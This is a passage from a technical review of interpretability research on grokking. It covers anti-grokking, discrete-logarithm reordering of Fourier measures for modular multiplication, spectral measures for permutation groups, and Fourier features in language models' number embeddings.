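A second task shows that measurable progress does not always occur during a plateau. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained a network to tell ordered from disordered snapshots of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. The trained network relied on the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. During the plateau, the correlation between the neurons and the energy stayed roughly constant, and most of the change in the weights was simple shrinkage. The early rise of Fourier features in modular addition is therefore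 not a general property of grokking.

### Anti-grokking

A network that has generalised may later stop generalising. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks far beyond the usual stopping point and found that test accuracy eventually collapsed while training accuracy remained perfect, which they call anti-grokking. It occurred in a transformer trained on modular addition and in an MLP trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. They say that test accuracy fell back to chance in both networks, but their plot for the digits shows it falling to about 50%, while random guessing would give 10%.

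Their main warning sign is a "correlation trap". They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, multiply the shuffled matrix by its own transpose, and compute the eigenvalues of the product. Random matrix theory gives the range in which these eigenvalues should lie, and an eigenvalue far above that range is a trap. Shuffling every entry destroys the original singular directions, unlike shuffling the rows of an embedding. A trap must therefore come from the values of the entries, for example from a few extremely large ones or an average far from zero.

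In the digit network, neither hidden layer had any traps until the collapse. Without weight decay, the first layer then had 7.5 on average and the second had one. With a small amount of weight decay, the first layer had two and the second had one, and accuracy fell only slightly. The modular addition network also developed many traps when its test accuracy fell.

A trap caused by a nonzero average would not show up in the singular values of the centred embedding, because subtracting the mean row removes it. If the entries of a 113 × 128 matrix have a standard deviation of s and an average of 0.3s, the average alone contributes a singular value of about 0.3s × √(113 × 128) = 36s, well above the upper limit of about 21.9s for a random matrix centred on zero. Anyone looking for traps should keep the original matrix as well as the centred one.

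The second sign is the power-law exponent α, which describes how quickly the large eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrix become rarer as their size increases. In the theory behind the method, the ideal value is 2. In the modular addition network, α for the embedding was close to 2 at peak test accuracy and rose to about 3.1 during the collapse. In the digit network, the average for the two hidden layers fell from 2.9 to 1.1. Either a rise or a fall in α can therefore signal trouble. Prakash and Martin also warn that the fit is unreliable for modular addition, where a layer may have only one or a few very large eigenvalues instead of a long tail.

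The collapse in the digit network did not show clearly in three other progress measures: the fraction of inactive neurons, the entropy of the weights' absolute values, and the change in the outputs after removing 10% of the weights. The fraction of inactive neurons, for example, was similar at peak accuracy and after the collapse.

Traps and power-law exponents do not depend on the order of the numbers, so they can't show whether an embedding still contains its waves when test accuracy collapses. Fourier norms from checkpoints before and after the collapse would show whether the waves had disappeared. If they remained, restricted loss would show whether they could still produce the right answers with everything else removed.

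## Other arithmetic tasks and number tokens in language models

Taking the Fourier transform over numbers in counting order suits addition in particular. An embedding for multiplication can consist of a few perfect circles and still have a flat Fourier spectrum unless the numbers are reordered. Whatever the order, its singular values show that its rank is low, but they don't show what pattern makes it low.

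### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

For any prime p, there is a number g, called a generator, whose powers run through all the non-zero numbers mod p before repeating. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of g that produces it. For p = 7, one generator is 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cosine wave of frequency 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

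To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents. The sum is 9, which is 3 mod 6, and the number with exponent 3 is 6. This is correct because 4 × 5 = 20, which is 6 mod 7. Multiplying non-zero numbers mod p is therefore the same as adding mod p − 1 under new labels.

The measurement puts the rows of E in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then follows the usual Fourier procedure with p − 1 in place of p. It leaves out the row for 0, which has no logarithm. Using 5, the other generator for p = 7, negates each logarithm mod 6. This only reverses the sign of the sine waves, so every frequency keeps its share. For larger primes, a different generator can also move the shares between frequencies, but their values stay the same. The number 2 is not a generator for p = 7 because its powers mod 7 are only 1, 2 and 4.

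In counting order, the wave in the table takes the values 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, which look like noise. A classical result about Gauss sums implies that if the non-zero numbers form a circle in logarithm order, with 0 at its centre, the ordinary Fourier transform gives every frequency exactly the same norm. At p = 7, each of the three frequencies has a share of one third. The ordinary spectrum of a perfectly organised embedding can therefore be even flatter than that of a random one.

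In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) tested the reordering on a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication mod 113, using the 2023 settings and generator 3. The network memorised its training products by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

| Measure | Counting order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the norms | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
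| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen calls the quantity in the second row the inverse participation ratio, but it is the reciprocal of the ratio defined earlier under that name. For counting order, Nguyen used waves that repeat every 112 numbers instead of every 113. This differs slightly from the standard transform, but not by nearly enough to explain the contrast.

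The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 is half of 112, so its wave alternates between 1 and −1, separating squares mod 113 from non-squares. Its sine is zero everywhere, so it takes up one direction instead of two, and the four frequencies need only seven directions.

Nguyen reports an effective rank of 10.3 without giving the formula. If the 4.1 frequencies come from squared norms, the participation ratio of the singular values can't exceed 8.2, so 10.3 probably comes from a formula that gives weak directions more weight.

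Further runs with ten primes from 59 to 113 each had four to seven key frequencies. At p = 113, about 80% of random seeds led to the same mechanism, so some networks may solve the task differently.

Singular values can still be used without the right ordering of the numbers. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) uses a Fourier measure for addition but singular values for multiplication, because ordinary waves don't simplify the multiplication table. It computes the singular values of matrices that describe how the two inputs interact, not of embeddings. Reordering the numbers would allow the Fourier measure to be used for multiplication too.

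### Fourier Frequency Density and Fourier Coefficient Ratio

Before the reordering result, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues analysed several operations in counting order in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers for p = 97 and introduced two measures. Let μₖ and νₖ be the lists of cosine and sine coefficients at frequency k, and let n = (p − 1)/2 be the number of frequencies.

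- **Fourier Frequency Density (FFD)** counts the cosine norms that exceed half the largest cosine norm and the sine norms that exceed half the largest sine norm, then divides the total by 2n.
- **Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR)** is the average over all frequencies of the smaller of ‖μₖ‖/‖νₖ‖ and ‖νₖ‖/‖μₖ‖.

A flat spectrum has an FFD of 1, while four equally strong circles on a weak background have an FFD of 4/48, or about 0.08. FCR is 1 when cosines and sines are equally strong at every frequency and 0 when each frequency has only one of them. The printed formulas sum over only the first half of the numbers, but the published code sums over all of them, as the standard transform does.

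| Operation | FFD during training | FCR during training |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and a − b | Falls | Stays high |
| ab | Stays at 1 | Falls |
| ab + b | Falls | Falls |

Furuta and colleagues conclude that multiplication uses all frequencies, with a bias towards cosines. Circles in logarithm order can account for both observations. The flat spectrum keeps FFD at 1. The bias arises because changing a to −a adds (p − 1)/2 to the logarithm, which leaves waves of even logarithm frequency unchanged and flips the sign of those of odd frequency. In counting order, the even waves therefore contain only cosines and the odd waves only sines.

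Three of Nguyen's four key frequencies are even. If all four had equal squared norms and separate directions, the sine norms would be 0.58 times the cosine norms at every ordinary frequency. The row for 0 also contributes only cosines, but at p = 97 it would need to be about ten times as long as each of the other rows to contribute as much as they do combined.

The same symmetry may explain why FCR falls for a² + b². A number and its negative have the same square, so they can share an embedding, and only cosines are equal at a and −a. Furuta and colleagues also found that for aⁿ + bⁿ, FCR falls further when n is even.

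FCR gives every frequency equal weight, which limits its use for addition. If four of the 48 frequencies carry the signal, the other 44 determine most of the average. FCR can therefore stay high even if the circles for those four frequencies have flattened into lines.

The timing of the two measures is also less informative than it looks. Furuta and colleagues report that each measure levels off at about the same time as test accuracy, but the timing of FFD depends on its threshold. With a threshold below one half, FFD started to fall only after accuracy had reached 100%, and with a higher threshold it fell too early. They chose one half based on these comparisons.

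Furuta and colleagues froze random embeddings throughout training, and the networks still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Fourier structure appeared in the unembedding instead, so a flat embedding spectrum doesn't rule out a Fourier method in the later layers.

Their transfer experiments support the logarithm account. Freezing an embedding from an addition network hindered learning multiplication, and vice versa. But freezing the layers between the embedding and the unembedding, after training them on either task, sped up learning of the other. We would expect this if the networks multiply waves in the same way for both tasks and differ mainly in how they assign numbers to positions on the circles.

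The subtraction network's embedding resembles the addition network's, but its later layers differ. Keeping only the key frequencies in the output scores halved the loss for addition, to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, but raised it from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71 for subtraction. The subtraction network therefore needed information outside its key frequencies, and the peaks in its embedding did not show this.

### Division

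Division becomes subtraction of logarithms, so the same reordering should work. Furuta and colleagues left division out because it requires a division into cases.

In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) studied MLPs with learned embeddings. With the tokens in counting order, the embeddings' Fourier spectrum had clear peaks for addition and multiplication but was more diffuse for division. They interpret the diffuse spectrum as a limit of periodic encoding for complex tasks.

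The diffuse spectrum could equally come from taking the transform in the wrong order. Even a perfect embedding for division would have a flat spectrum in counting order, so the comparison doesn't show that division lacks periodic structure. The peaks for multiplication are harder to explain, since neither transformer study found them. They could come from incomplete circles, since only full circles give an exactly flat spectrum, or the MLPs could have learned another method. Repeating the transform in logarithm order would help distinguish these possibilities.

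### Permutations and other non-commutative groups

No reordering turns permutations into points on a circle, because the order in which two permutations are applied usually matters, whereas rotating a plane by two angles gives the same result in either order. For example, swapping the first two of three cards and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the same swaps in the opposite order.

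Matrices can replace waves because matrix multiplication also depends on order. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the combined permutation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), found that networks trained on group operations learn irreducible representations, which don't split into smaller independent parts.

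The 120 permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their matrices have 120 entries in total, the sum of the squared dimensions, and these entries form an orthogonal basis for functions on the permutations. We can measure an embedding by projecting it onto this basis and pooling the coefficients for each representation, as the Fourier norm pools the cosine and sine at each frequency.

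Unlike in the cyclic case, the random baseline differs between representations, because a larger one includes more basis functions. After centring, the baseline is about 13% for a representation of dimension 4 and 30% for the one of dimension 6. One representation of dimension 4 can also take up 16 singular directions, whereas a frequency takes up at most two. A rank of 16 could therefore come from one representation here and from eight frequencies in modular addition.

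Here too, a peak in the spectrum doesn't determine which method a network uses. In 2024, Stander and colleagues described networks that sort permutations into cosets, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that send the first object to the third position. Apart from a constant, the functions that mark these cosets are combinations of the entries of a four-dimensional representation. A network that uses cosets could therefore have the same spectrum as one that multiplies matrices.

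Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested how forcing a transformer's internal vectors to have length 1 affects learning on cyclic and non-commutative tasks. For multiplication mod 113, the constraint reduced the average time to 95% test accuracy from about 28,000 epochs to 2,200. For permutations of five objects, eight of ten ordinary networks generalised within 100,000 epochs, but none of the ten constrained networks did. Yildirim attributes this contrast to the constraint, which suits circular representations. But unit-length vectors can still hold representations of dimension 4 or more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a problem with training.

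### Several tasks in one embedding

An embedding that serves several tasks may need more than one basis. Dalal and colleagues report that networks trained on addition and subtraction use one Fourier spectrum for both tasks. In networks trained on addition and multiplication, the two tasks' spectra share embedding dimensions, which makes it harder to intervene on one task alone. Applying their Fourier penalty to separate groups of dimensions separated the two spectra.

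An embedding for p = 97 could devote half its squared norm to four equal circles for addition and half to circles for multiplication, all in separate planes. In counting order, the multiplication half adds about 1% to each of the 48 frequencies. The spectrum then has four peaks of about 13.5% each, and the background looks like noise but contains all of the embedding's structure for multiplication. In logarithm order, the addition half forms a similar background. It is therefore worth measuring a background in the basis of every task the network has learned before treating it as noise.

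### Number tokens in a language model

Numbers are a small part of a language model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, the whole numbers from 0 to 520 make up about 1% of the 50,257 tokens. The singular values of the full embedding matrix therefore mostly describe words and word fragments, so the analysis has to start by selecting the number rows and subtracting their mean.

The numbers also don't wrap around from 999 to 0, and an embedding may contain a direction along which they increase steadily. The Fourier basis treats such a trend as a sawtooth with a jump at the end. For the numbers 0 to 999, a straight line gives 61% of its squared norm to frequency 1 and 15% to frequency 2, though it contains no wave. This leakage falls quickly at higher frequencies, with only 0.006% reaching frequency 100, which has a period of 10 numbers. It therefore barely affects peaks at short periods, but strong low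 frequencies may only reflect the size of the numbers. Subtracting a fitted line from each column before the transform removes this effect.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found peaks in GPT-2-XL's number embeddings at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Patterns with these periods all repeat every ten numbers, as the last digit does. Other pre-trained models had similar peaks. When they instead trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on addition alone, its embedding had no peaks at short periods. Its accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 99.7% for the pre-trained model after fine-tuning.

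To test how the fine-tuned model uses these frequencies, they removed them from the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. High frequencies are those with periods of about ten or less.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing low frequencies from the MLP layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Removing high frequencies from attention caused errors smaller than 6. So the low frequencies supply the approximate size of the answer and the high frequencies supply its exact value. But the filters act after the embedding, so the table doesn't show that these frequencies came from it.

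A second experiment tests the embedding more directly. GPT-2-small reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from random weights. When it started with a frozen pre-trained embedding and random weights elsewhere, it reached 100% with all five seeds. The pre-trained embedding clearly helps, but besides the peaks at short periods it contains the size of each number and much else. Repeating the experiment with those peaks removed from the frozen embedding would show how much they contribute.

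Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), describe number representations in three language models as a helix, which combines a linear term with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Because the linear term captures steady growth with the number, that growth doesn't have to appear as low-frequency Fourier components. Their evidence comes from the models' activations, not the embedding matrix.

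### Peaks that come from word frequency

Some of the peaks in number embeddings may reflect how often people write each number more than they reflect arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word embeddings they examined. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because round numbers are more common.

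To test whether the embeddings contain usable information, they trained linear classifiers to predict a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. They report Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 for T = 10. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed near chance on the same data, even though its peak at period 10 was larger.

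The peak measures how far apart the average embeddings of the ten groups are, not the spread within each group. Suppose a one-column embedding gives even numbers an average of 0 and odd numbers an average of 1. The strength at period 2 is the same whether the values within each group vary by 0.1 or by 100, but in the second case the groups overlap almost completely. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to beat chance.

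They then altered the training text to find out what the classifier depends on:

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Context of only two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, overall frequencies kept | About 0 |

All five versions produced nearly the same Fourier peaks, so word frequency alone is enough to create them. Usable information about the last digit, however, comes from which words and numbers appear together. Fu and colleagues include the 2023 grokking work among studies that inferred modular structure from spectra, but that work also tested the frequencies by removing them.

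How often a token appears can also affect the singular values. AlquBoj and colleagues point out that weight decay shrinks every token's vector at each step, while the gradient acts only when the token appears in the batch. In their simplified equation for gradient descent, the vector of a token with probability q, a constant gradient g and weight decay λ settles at −qg/λ. If two tokens have the same g and one is ten times as common, its vector ends up ten times as long.

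If many number tokens share a direction in this way, differences in how often they occur are enough to produce a large singular value. Adam rescales gradients, so the effect in a real language model need not be proportional. Comparing each leading singular direction with the log token counts would show whether token frequency accounts for that direction.

### Changes during pre-training

Number embeddings in language models appear to develop gradually. Fu and colleagues followed a transformer through pre-training and found that the Fourier power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of the classifiers both rose smoothly.

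Studies of the wider vocabulary also find that embeddings change gradually. *Context Staircase* (2026) follows the 200 most frequent eligible tokens and reports that the geometry of their embeddings first reflects which tokens tend to come next, then other statistical structure. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that in the Pythia language models, the embeddings' correlations with linguistic features peaked after about 15% of training, but the embeddings kept changing substantially. A study of embedding spectra therefore needs checkpoints from the whole run, even if such correlations stabilize early.

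Training on arithmetic can introduce wrap-around, which ordinary numbers lack. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights to add numbers of up to nine digits, with three digits in each token. Each output token was therefore a sum mod 1,000, including any carry, and the embeddings developed sharp spectral peaks and near-perfect classification for T = 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted in a single token, there was no wrap-around, the spectra varied with the optimiser and seed, and classification stayed near chance.

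The periods also depended on the number system. Six-digit addition in base 15 produced perfect classification for T = 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and classification stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, so addition in those bases splits into two smaller independent problems, whereas 16 is a power of 2 and doesn't split this way.
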